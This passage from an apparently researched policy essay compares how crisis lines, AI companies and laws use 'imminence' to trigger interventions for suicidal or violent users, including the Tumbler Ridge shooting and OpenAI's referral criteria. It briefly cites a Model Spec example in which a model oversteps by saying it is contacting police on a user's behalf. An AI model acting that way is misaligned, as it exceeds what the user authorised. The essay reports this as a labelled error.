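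None of this evidence separates the effects of active rescue from those of the roughly 99% of calls that end without it. If 988 had never acted without consent, it might have saved fewer people, because counsellors couldn't have sent help during some attempts, or it might have saved more, because people afraid of unwanted intervention would have called. No one seems to have compared the two policies. The case for sending help is strongest when an attempt has begun, since waiting may be fatal and the counsellor doesn't have to predict an attempt. The case is weaker when the counsellor only expects an attempt soon, because clinicians are bad at such short-term predictions.

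### What a chatbot company could copy

Of crisis lines' practices, the order of steps applies best to AI assistants. A company could keep the imminence threshold for calling the police and require, as 988 does, that someone first try to get the user's agreement to a milder intervention.

The rule that counsellors must ask everyone about suicide is harder to apply to AI assistants. The guide justifies it partly on the grounds that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet hasn't done that and would find the question bizarre, so a company would need some sign of distress before having its assistant ask. Neil, the invented user, had given several by his third week. A 988 counsellor would have asked him directly and, if he had admitted to suicidal thoughts but no plan, would have talked with him more fully and made a safety plan with him,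 without involving the police.

A company would mostly need money to train its reviewers, put a supervisor on every shift and review each referral within three days. The volunteers' record suggests that it should also give reviewers regular practice. But 988's counsellor talks to the person, tries a milder plan and hears whether it works before deciding whether to send help without consent. At a company like OpenAI, the model has the conversation and a reviewer reads it afterwards. The reviewer can't find out whether the user would have agreed to a milder plan, such as letting a sister come over, unless the model has already asked.

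A chatbot may have much more information about someone's past few weeks than a counsellor who has never spoken to them, but less about where they are tonight. Even for 988's centres, emergency services failed to find the person about one time in eight, and a company with only an email address or an old billing address could do worse. If the company sends officers to the wrong home, a stranger has to deal with them and the user gets no help.

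Scale is another difficulty. OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the company sent emergency services for 0.8% of them, it would do so more than 9,000 times a week, compared with about 5,000 times a month at 988. The rate under 988's rules might well be higher than 0.8%, since many people, unlike these users, call 988 about something other than suicide.

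Responsibility for the person is the hardest part of crisis lines' practice for AI companies to copy. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians, unlike AI systems, accept a duty of care, with enforceable legal limits on when and how they may act. Not all 988 centres are staffed by clinicians, but centres must confirm that emergency services reached the person or, if they can't, record what they did. A company that called the police and did not follow up would have taken on the power to send help without the duty to find out whether it arrived.

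## Where do company policies and AI laws use imminence now?

988 counsellors need to establish imminent risk only before sending help against someone's wishes. OpenAI likewise requires an imminent threat before it reports possible violence to the police, but it also uses imminence to decide when a model should warn someone about a hazard on camera. For responses stronger than a warning but less drastic than a police report, companies mostly use looser triggers, such as a "serious safety concern". The main state laws on companion chatbots require a response to suicidal users whether or not the danger is imminent.

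### When the model should interrupt

The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version includes a rule called "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", which mainly covers accidents and other physical dangers. It is a root rule, which means that neither users nor businesses that build products on the models can turn it off.

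Part of the rule covers live video. If a user is working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, the model should warn him. If a user steps away from a lit stove while cooking, OpenAI counts a remark about the unattended pan as a mistake, but the model should speak up once dark smoke is coming from the pan. In unclear cases, it should wait for "sufficient signal that danger is imminent".

This imminence threshold governs a spoken warning, which is about the mildest intervention possible. It makes sense for stoves because people often step away from them without harm, and anyone whose assistant commented each time would soon turn the camera off. Smoke is also a clear sign that usually appears while there is still time to act, whereas suicide often gives no such sign.

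The threshold applies only when the model would interrupt the user. If the user asks for help, the model gives it no matter how distant the danger is. For example, if someone holds up a chainsaw and asks how to use it, the model should assume the person is a beginner and recommend professional guidance.

The rule also limits what the model may do when danger seems close. In one example, a frightened user writes that a stranger is hanging around outside her home at night and won't leave. The model should tell her to call emergency services. OpenAI gives the label "overstepping" to a reply in which the model says it is contacting the police for her.

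### When a user may be suicidal

The rule on self-harm is also a root rule, but it applies much earlier. The model should give a supportive, safety-focused reply whenever the context "strongly suggests a credible risk" to the user's safety or life, even if the user has stated no intention of self-harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wonders whether everyone would be better off if the user went away for good. In another, a user who has lost his job and can't pay his rent asks where to buy an item that people sometimes use for self-harm. The model should say it is worried about him and suggest a helpline. It breaks the rule if it sympathises about the job and then tells him which shops to try.

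"Credible" refers to the likelihood of harm and the evidence for it, while "safety or life" refers to severity. This trigger has no time condition. Imminence applies only at the next step, where the model should always advise people to seek immediate help if they are in imminent danger.

In OpenAI's sample reply to a user in the United States who says he might actually kill himself, the model acknowledges how he feels, encourages him to reach out to someone he trusts and gives him two crisis lines. It tells him to contact emergency services or a hotline right away if he is "in immediate danger or thinking about harming" himself. Because that instruction is conditional, the model can leave him to judge how soon he might act.

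That avoids a prediction clinicians make badly, and it burdens the user very little. But it relies on a person in crisis to recognise an emergency and to want help. The sentence treats immediate danger and thoughts of self-harm alike, although they call for different responses. Someone who has had passing thoughts of suicide for years may need a regular therapist much more than an ambulance.

The two rules therefore use imminence differently. For a hazard on video, imminence determines whether the model speaks up. For self-harm, the model should already be responding, and imminence determines only how urgently it should point the user to outside help. This difference is sensible because offering kindness to someone who doesn't need it does much less harm than staying silent with someone who is suicidal.

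Oddly, none of the Spec's sample replies on self-harm asks the user directly about suicide, as a 988 counsellor has to. The replies offer sympathy, phone numbers and sometimes a willingness to listen. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested also asked about safety less often than they urged outside help. The Spec can't explain how other companies' chatbots behave, but its examples don't correct this habit.

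Under a separate rule on mental health conversations, the model should be warm, suggest further support where appropriate, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. Users can override this rule, so someone can ask the model to stop mentioning therapists, but they can't turn off its response to a credible risk to their life.

### Earlier signs, and threats to other people

According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI extended the self-harm rule to signs of delusions and mania in October 2025. In one example, a user has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The model should suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone close, rather than start by listing flights. Nothing suggests that this person will come to serious harm tomorrow. OpenAI wants the model to respond because the person's judgement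 seems to be failing, which is closer to a need-for-treatment standard than to a dangerousness criterion.

The same update added a rule about the user's ties to other people. If someone says they might stop talking to all their friends, the model should point out that this could leave them lonelier and ask whether they have told anyone how they feel.

Under these rules, the model should have responded to Neil, the invented user from earlier, well before any emergency. His request in the second week for excuses to miss a birthday might not have been enough, because he never said he was giving up on people. But in the third week he wrote that his sister would have an easier life without him to worry about. That is very close to OpenAI's example of an indirect sign, so the model should have given him a supportive, safety-focused reply.

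The Spec gives less guidance when the danger is to someone else. If a user writes that he wants to shoot someone, the model should suggest that he talk to a person he trusts or seek professional support. The Spec's sample reply doesn't ask whom he means, whether he has a plan or when he might act. OpenAI's human reviewers, who decide whether to go to the police, need that information to judge whether a threat is imminent. If the model doesn't ask, they have to rely on whatever the user volunteers.

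### The 2026 version

OpenAI has since replaced the wording described above. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the general approach to crises has probably survived, though particular lines about imminent danger may have changed.

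The new guidance on context could matter more for slow-building risk than any change to those lines. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it covers the use of past chats and memories. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or revealing private information. A model that did this well could connect Neil's request for an advertisement to rehome his dog with what he had said about his sister two weeks earlier. A model that was too cautious about overgeneralising might treat the advertisement as an ordinary writing task.

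OpenAI also wants the model to respect people's choices. The model can raise consequences that users may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the case of Neil's long letter to his sister, this favours asking why he is writing it now over refusing to help. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so all of these rules describe the company's aims.

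### Teenagers get earlier help

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". When there is a credible risk, the model should intervene early, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. It should also refuse to help a teenager conceal harm. If the risk is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

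The principles for teenagers follow the same pattern as the adult rule. They reserve urgent advice for imminent risk and call for a milder response to any credible risk. But the milder response goes further for teenagers, because the model should steer them towards a particular kind of person before there is any emergency. That is easier to justify for a 14-year-old, whose parents are already responsible for her, than for a 46-year-old man. It can still go wrong if she is afraid of a parent, which is a good reason for the principles to include other trusted adults and professionals.

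Some adults will get the teenagers' rules too. When OpenAI announced the principles, it was starting to roll out a system that estimates a user's age. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18 until they prove otherwise.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has used the phrase "acute distress" for two very different interventions. In autumn 2025 it was sending parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that handled them better, which has almost no downside for the user. It also alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress, which can greatly reduce the teenager's privacy. OpenAI may well require stronger evidence before it alerts a parent, but its public wording doesn't show whether it does.

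In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. Like 988's policy, this plan would require imminence only for the last and most coercive step. Five months later, OpenAI had apparently not acted on it. Parental alerts may also have changed since, because OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a post from 30 October 2026 announcing new protections for teenagers.

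With Trusted Contact, the version for adults, the user invites someone, who has a week to accept. Either person can end the arrangement later. Once it is active, a "serious safety concern" about self-harm triggers each stage: ChatGPT's warning to the user, the human review, and the alert to the contact. The alert includes a link to advice on having a sensitive conversation.

"Serious" describes how grave the danger is, and the phrase does not require the harm to be soon. Reviewers need only think that the conversation *may* indicate such a concern. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase further, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same user. OpenAI also concedes that an alert may not always reflect exactly what the person is going through. But a loose standard is easier to defend here than it would be for contacting the police, because the user chose the contact in advance and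 knows that the contact may be alerted.

The warning to the user may be the most useful stage. Before a reviewer reads anything, it encourages him to contact the person who would be alerted, so a false alarm causes no more than one awkward message. If the concern is justified, he may reach that person the same evening and make the alert unnecessary.

Neil had named his sister, so a rule without an imminence requirement could in principle have involved her by the third week. But the monitoring screens for talk of self-harm, which he never mentioned. It might have flagged his remark about her life being easier, depending on how broadly OpenAI's system applies the term. Removing the imminence requirement doesn't help someone like him much if the evidence still has to be explicit.

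### Anthropic and other companies

In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that scans conversations in its Claude app for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. Including fiction makes the trigger very broad, so a novelist who is in no danger can set it off. That seems reasonable, because she can ignore the banner.

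Anthropic's published protocol refers to the "specificity and imminency" of a risk in connection with reports that come from outside its automated detection. Someone who reports a worrying user may supply details that no classifier has, such as a date or a named victim. Specificity affects how strong the evidence is, and imminence affects how quickly staff need to act. Staff can use both to decide which report to read next without ignoring those that seem less urgent. Using them as conditions that a report must meet before anyone acts on it would do more harm.

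Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, has a simpler default with no time limit. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, and businesses that build on Claude cannot override this. Read broadly, the default would cover the man who intends to end his life after his mother dies, although giving him an emergency number tonight would not be the most helpful reply.

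Other companies also put helplines at the bottom of the ladder and ask for no sign of urgency:

- **Google** announced in April 2026 that Gemini would show a one-touch link to a crisis hotline when a conversation suggested a possible crisis over suicide or self-harm. The link then stays available for the rest of the conversation.
- **Character.AI**, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced a pop-up in 2024 that certain phrases about self-harm or suicide set off. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters at all, which avoids judging any individual teenager's risk.
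- **Meta** said in 2025 that it was training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert resources on self-harm instead of discussing it with them. In early 2026 it announced that Instagram would alert supervising parents if a teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short period, and that similar alerts for conversations with its AI would follow.

Meta's alert for searches is unusual because it depends on repetition. A single search could be for homework, while several in a short time suggest a more serious reason. The rule wouldn't catch a decline as slow as Neil's, but it shows that a company can base a trigger on a pattern without predicting when anyone will act.

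### The chatbot laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service or certain other narrow purposes. To offer a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. The protocol must include a notice referring the user to a crisis service if the user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

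New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers "AI companions" that simulate a sustained human relationship, and requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. Once the system detects such an expression, it has to refer the user to a crisis service. Washington State passed a similar law in 2026 that takes effect in 2027 and also covers signs of eating disorders.

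All three laws apply based on what the user expresses, whether that is a plan for tonight or a vague wish not to wake up. This broad trigger suits the laws because they require only a referral. None requires a company to have a person read the conversation, tell a relative or call the police. Legislators have in effect set a minimum at the second level of the ladder and left any further steps to the companies.

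The minimum is narrow because it depends on what the user expresses. California's law doesn't define suicidal ideation. "I want to die" clearly counts, Neil's remark about his sister might, and his advertisement for the dog almost certainly doesn't. A company could comply by detecting only explicit statements. Under New York's "reasonable efforts" standard, officials could argue that a company should also look for well-known indirect signs, but the law doesn't list any.

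It is also unclear which products the laws cover, since people use general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT for both spreadsheets and companionship. California's definition depends partly on what a system is capable of, so it could well include these assistants. New York's depends more on whether a system is designed to simulate a relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings.

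### What counts as "evidence-based"?

From July 2027, operators in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal ideation. The law also requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define "evidence-based" or name an approved method.

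One plausible reading of the law is that companies should use an established clinical scale, such as the Columbia scale. But clinicians developed such scales for people answering direct questions, so a chatbot that never asks the questions isn't properly using the scale, even if its developers borrowed the categories. Another reading would allow a classifier that agreed often enough with clinicians' labels on a sample of real conversations. That agreement would be evidence that the classifier recognises suicidal ideation in text, but not that it can predict who will attempt suicide or when. Since the law asks operators to measure ideation and not to predict deaths, the second reading seems adequate, provided companies publish how many cases their classifiers miss.

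The law doesn't require them to publish that. Without it, the number of referrals could mislead people. A company that shows its banner in response to every sad song lyric would report more referrals than one that looks only for real danger, and so would a company with more suicidal users. A low number could mean that a system avoids false alarms or that it misses people in danger. McBain and colleagues found that counts like these also depend heavily on definitions, so differences between companies' figures may mostly reflect the definitions they chose.

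The laws also don't specify what the chatbot should do after the notice, such as whether to keep talking, ask a direct question or check on the user the next day. A company that shows the number and ends the conversation could comply with the referral requirement while doing what Saltz and Leibowicz warned against.

California and New York, the first two states to act, enforce their laws differently. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. Either kind of case could lead courts to define "reasonable" or "evidence-based," which each company defines for itself until then.

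### The rules by response level

The table orders the main rules by how much each response burdens the user. The Model Spec entries follow the October 2025 text.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Must harm be imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, hazards on live video | Sufficient signal of imminent danger | Spoken warning | Yes |
| Model Spec, self-harm | Credible risk, stated or indirect | Supportive reply and sources of help | No |
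| Model Spec, self-harm | Imminent danger to the user | Advice to seek immediate help | Yes |
| Under-18 principles | Credible risk to a teenager | Early help; encouragement to involve a trusted adult | No |
| Under-18 principles | Imminent risk to a teenager | Urging to contact emergency services or a crisis line | Yes |
| Claude's constitution | Risk to life | Emergency services or basic safety information | No |
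| Claude's classifier | Possible suicidal ideation, or fiction about suicide or self-harm | Helpline banner | No |
| California, New York and Washington laws | User expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | No |
| Anthropic's protocol, outside reports | A report about a user | Staff assessment | A factor, alongside specificity |
| Trusted Contact | Serious safety concern about self-harm | Warning to the user, human review, then an alert | No |
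| ChatGPT parental alerts | Signs of acute distress | Alert to a parent | No |
| OpenAI's police referrals | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | Report to the police | Yes |

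## What did the Tumbler Ridge shooting show about a threshold for calling the police?

OpenAI's rule for when to refer users to the police came under scrutiny in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT eight months earlier without alerting the police. Canadian ministers and many of the victims' families concluded that the company should have done so.

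### From the flag to the attack

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian authorities, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder, which drew on a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action.

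On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home and six people at the local secondary school (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). She injured more than two dozen others and died at the school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. After her name became public, it also found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

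### Which condition kept the police out?

O'Leary wrote that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted OpenAI's threshold as a "credible or imminent plan". A believable plan for next year would meet the threshold as The Standard quoted it, but not as O'Leary worded it.

If both conditions applied, the reviewers could have had three reasons for holding back. They might have thought she was writing fiction or venting, taken her seriously but seen no sign that she would act soon, or seen violent ideas but nothing they would call a plan. O'Leary did not say which reason applied, and only the second counts against an imminence threshold. If the reviewers didn't believe her, for example, removing the word "imminent" from the rule would not have changed their decision.

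The reviewers were right about the timing, though. The attack was eight months away, which nobody would ordinarily call imminent, and the shooter may not even have decided on it yet. Better evidence about the date could not have helped, because even reviewers who knew everything would have known that she was extremely dangerous but that the danger was not imminent. OpenAI's staff could have applied the threshold perfectly and still had no grounds to call the police, which is the most troubling fact in the case for anyone who defends the threshold.

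### Did the threshold move?

O'Leary's letter of 26 February described new referral criteria. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help them with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and a better system for detecting banned users who return.

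O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack, although Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* treated them as a promise about the future. If the looser criteria were already in use by the winter, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned under the old ones, and the shooter's account would have come up again. O'Leary did not mention any such check, which would take little work because a company that loosens its criteria already has a list of the cases it turned down.

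OpenAI's published rule still requires imminence. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). On paper, OpenAI changed only the evidence of imminence it needs. Reviewers can now infer from other signs that violence may be close, even if the user hasn't typed a date. This change is sensible because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen.

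But it doesn't explain why OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account. The attack came eight months later, so reviewers who inferred from her messages that it was imminent would have been mistaken, even though they had identified the right person. O'Leary's description of what the new criteria cover, a "potential risk of imminent violence", makes that mistake easy, since almost any credible threat carries some chance of early violence. The threshold therefore seems to have changed in practice while its wording stayed nearly the same. If so, reviewers and users can now infer very little from "imminent" about when OpenAI will call the police, and it would be clearer to say that a credible risk of grave harm is enough.

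American law may be one reason for keeping the word. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the government their customers' messages. The Act makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". Canadian law has a similar exception. Neither country's law required OpenAI to report anything.

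That American exception, though, requires the disclosure to be urgent, not the harm. A company about to ban a user could argue that it has to disclose now because it soon won't be able to monitor her. Nobody seems to have tested that argument in court, and a cautious company lawyer would feel safer disclosing a threat that sounds imminent.

### Threat assessment as the alternative

Threat assessment is a structured judgement of whether someone is moving towards violence, based on their behaviour over time. The US Secret Service developed much of the method by studying people who had attacked public figures and, later, schools. Assessors care less about whether someone has made a threat than about whether they are becoming willing and able to carry out an attack.

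Threat assessors look for warning behaviours, such as a growing fixation on a grievance or a target, admiration for earlier attackers, attempts to get a weapon, and talk of having no other way out. They pay special attention to plans that a person reveals to a third party, such as a classmate, because someone who intends an attack has good reason not to warn the target. A chatbot can now be that third party and, unlike a classmate, it keeps a complete record of what the person said.

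In threat assessment, timing affects how quickly a team responds, but not whether it looks into a case. Someone who has a weapon and has set a date for an attack needs a faster response than someone with only a grievance. When the early signs are weak, the team finds out more by talking to relatives, teachers and the police. It may then arrange treatment and keep in touch with the person for months.

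A serious weakness in the evidence behind the method is that many of the studies look only at people who carried out attacks, without comparing them to similar people who did not. Suppose researchers found that eight in ten school attackers had been fascinated by earlier shootings. The value of that warning sign would depend on how many other teenagers share the fascination. If one in a hundred do, the sign is 80 times as common among attackers, but if four in ten do, it is only twice as common. Researchers who study only attackers can't tell which is true. Even if the rate is one in a hundred, a province with 500,000 teenagers and one future attacker would have about 5,000 others who showed the sign.

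The main advantage of threat assessment is that it gives people something useful to do with a weak warning sign, even though it hasn't solved the problem of prediction. An assessor can ask another question, while a reviewer applying an imminence threshold can only decide whether to call the police.

OpenAI has adopted part of the method. Its reviewers consider "patterns of behavior over time", and a small number of cases go to a deeper investigation in which staff assess the overall risk with "structured criteria". But OpenAI still uses the result to decide whether the risk is imminent and credible. It also can't do the work that takes place outside the conversation, such as calling a user's school.

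To address this, Van Dort proposes a system modelled on the American one for reporting child sexual exploitation. Companies would have to send serious threats to a central tipline, where experts would take over the hardest judgement, which is whether to involve the police. The proposal might not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because it covers "credible threats of serious imminent harm", and Van Dort accepts that it may not resolve cases where such a threat is unclear.

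### Would a call have prevented the attack?

The police already knew the attacker. Officers had visited several times for mental health reasons and had at times taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). About two years before the attack, they had seized guns from the family home, then returned them after a successful court petition. The RCMP said police had never previously seized the two guns they believed she used (Global News, 2026).

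This history is a reason to doubt that a referral would have worked. The police had powers that OpenAI lacked and had met her more than once, but they had not prevented the attack. A report in June 2025 that she had written about gun violence might have led only to one more visit. Similarly, campus police questioned Poddar in 1969 and let him go because he seemed rational.

The same history also supports a referral. The police knew of a troubled teenager in a house that had contained guns, and OpenAI knew of a user who kept describing gun violence, but nobody knew both. Messages that looked ambiguous to a reviewer might have alarmed an officer who could open her file. The police would then have had eight months to check what guns were in the house or ask for a fuller psychiatric assessment.

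I find this the best argument for a lower threshold, because it doesn't depend on companies getting better at prediction. A company sees only the conversation, so it is poorly placed to judge whether a threat is credible or when it might be carried out. It might do better to refer the case to someone with more information. But it would then have to refer many cases that it couldn't itself recognise as serious, and most of them would involve harmless people.

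We don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI's reviewers looked at in the same month and decided not to refer, for the same reasons. The public heard about this one only because its owner went on to kill people. If there were ten such accounts, the failure to refer this one looks like a bad mistake, but if there were ten thousand, the reviewers had no realistic way of picking her out, and the police could not have followed up every case properly. A single attack can prove that a threshold sometimes misses a dangerous person, as every threshold short of reporting everyone does.

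Only OpenAI can fill this gap. It could apply the new criteria to the accounts it banned for violent content in mid-2025 and publish how many it would now refer. Researchers could then check a sample against court records to see how many of those users were later charged with violence.

The ban deserves more criticism than it has received. It punished a breach of the rules, but OpenAI could no longer monitor the user afterward, and the ban put no one else in a position to do so. She then returned on a second account, where any new warning signs would have appeared without the history needed to interpret them. In June 2025 OpenAI apparently saw only two options, banning her or calling the police, and neither suited a user whose behavior was worrying but who was not clearly about to act.

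### Referrals since the attack

Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to start far more of these contacts than the police do.

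It is hard to judge from the figure whether the new criteria work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a blog post on the announcement, notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter and no count of banned accounts. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals rose after February. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months.

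In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced some of the milder responses it had lacked in 2025. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July 2026, the company has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. None of these steps requires an imminent threat, and "fixating" is a term from threat assessment. Ending the chat is the most doubtful step because it may cut off someone who was still willing to talk.

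Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts two cases from press reports. In one, on a Friday in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a reporter that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested or charged him.

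In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, a review team read them, and Anthropic alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. This account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed it when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared.

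Both users named a target and claimed to have a weapon, so these were much easier cases than Tumbler Ridge. They still raise doubts about how companies use imminence. More than three days passed between the threat to Amodei and the call to the police. Either Anthropic thought the attack was imminent and acted dangerously slowly, or it was willing to call the police about a threat it didn't consider imminent. Brinsa complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which, because the company publishes no threshold for calling the police.

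Anthropic's threshold for calling the police may be low, at least for threats against itself. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), the company filed at least nine police reports during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned Claude conversations, and Anthropic handed over users' details even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible. The Focal is a little-known outlet, so this needs confirmation. If the report is right, it would be hard to justify demanding stronger evidence when strangers are at risk.

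### The lawsuits

By September 2026, families, survivors and school staff had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs allege that the company was negligent in not reporting the attacker's chats. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the 30 newest suits because it had walked away from mediation, and that the province intended to join the litigation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

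OpenAI asked the court on 18 September to dismiss the suits. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, because they concern the province's policing, mental health care, firearms rules and schools. Judging by that list, OpenAI's likely defence is that many other institutions had a chance to stop the attack. The choice of court could matter a good deal because *Tarasoff*, with its duty to protect a foreseeable victim, is a California precedent that would not bind a Canadian judge.

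### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses suicidal ideation or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone else, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. This requirement would apply however distant the harm may be. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes it as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

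But the bill neither requires companies to call the police nor specifies when they should. They would only have to disclose whatever criteria they already use. A new Digital Safety Commission could later issue guidance on when to contact law enforcement, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

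It isn't clear that the bill would have changed anything in June 2025. A person can describe scenarios of gun violence without expressing an intention to commit it, and a user who was interrupted could have closed the window. As of 5 December, the parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

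### Safety and privacy

The families' case rests on what OpenAI knew. Its own system found the account, and some of the employees who read the messages wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson. Any harm from a call would have been small compared with the loss of eight lives. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, and Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026). Ministers also raised accountability, since a private company had made a decision about public safety by its own rule, which nobody in Canada had approved.

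Privacy advocates worry that a lower threshold would also affect people who pose no danger. In an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, argues that vague duties and heavy fines will push companies to report too much. The police would then receive private conversations that they would normally need a judge's permission to obtain. People might also stop asking chatbots about terrorism, crime or their own mental health. Van Dort and OpenAI both raise a more immediate danger, that an unexpected police visit can frighten someone who has done nothing wrong and can escalate.

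Part of Neilson's objection is to monitoring itself, which OpenAI and Anthropic already do without any law requiring it. A lower threshold would change who learns what the monitoring finds. His point about judges is harder to answer. Police who want to read someone's messages usually have to persuade an independent person that they have good grounds, but when a company volunteers the messages, a reviewer's opinion replaces that check.

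The rights group OpenMedia suggested a partial remedy to the committee in November. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler explains that the group wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, and whether those effects are proportionate. For police referrals, the assessment would have to cover how many people a company reported and what happened to them. The families' lawyers and the privacy advocates could both use those figures.

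## Do AI assistants miss risk that builds slowly, and is the threshold to blame?

In Tumbler Ridge, an imminence threshold may well have stopped OpenAI's reviewers from acting on a danger they had noticed. But assistants and their operators can miss a slow-building risk for at least four reasons, and loosening the threshold would fix only one of them:

- **The threshold.** Someone notices the danger, but the rule says to wait because the harm doesn't look close.
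- **Memory.** The system judges each message or conversation separately, so the signs never add up.
- **Reading.** The system has the whole history, but the model doesn't recognise indirect signs or doesn't ask about them.
- **Follow-up.** The system recognises the danger and no rule forbids a response, but the response is late, harmful or missing.

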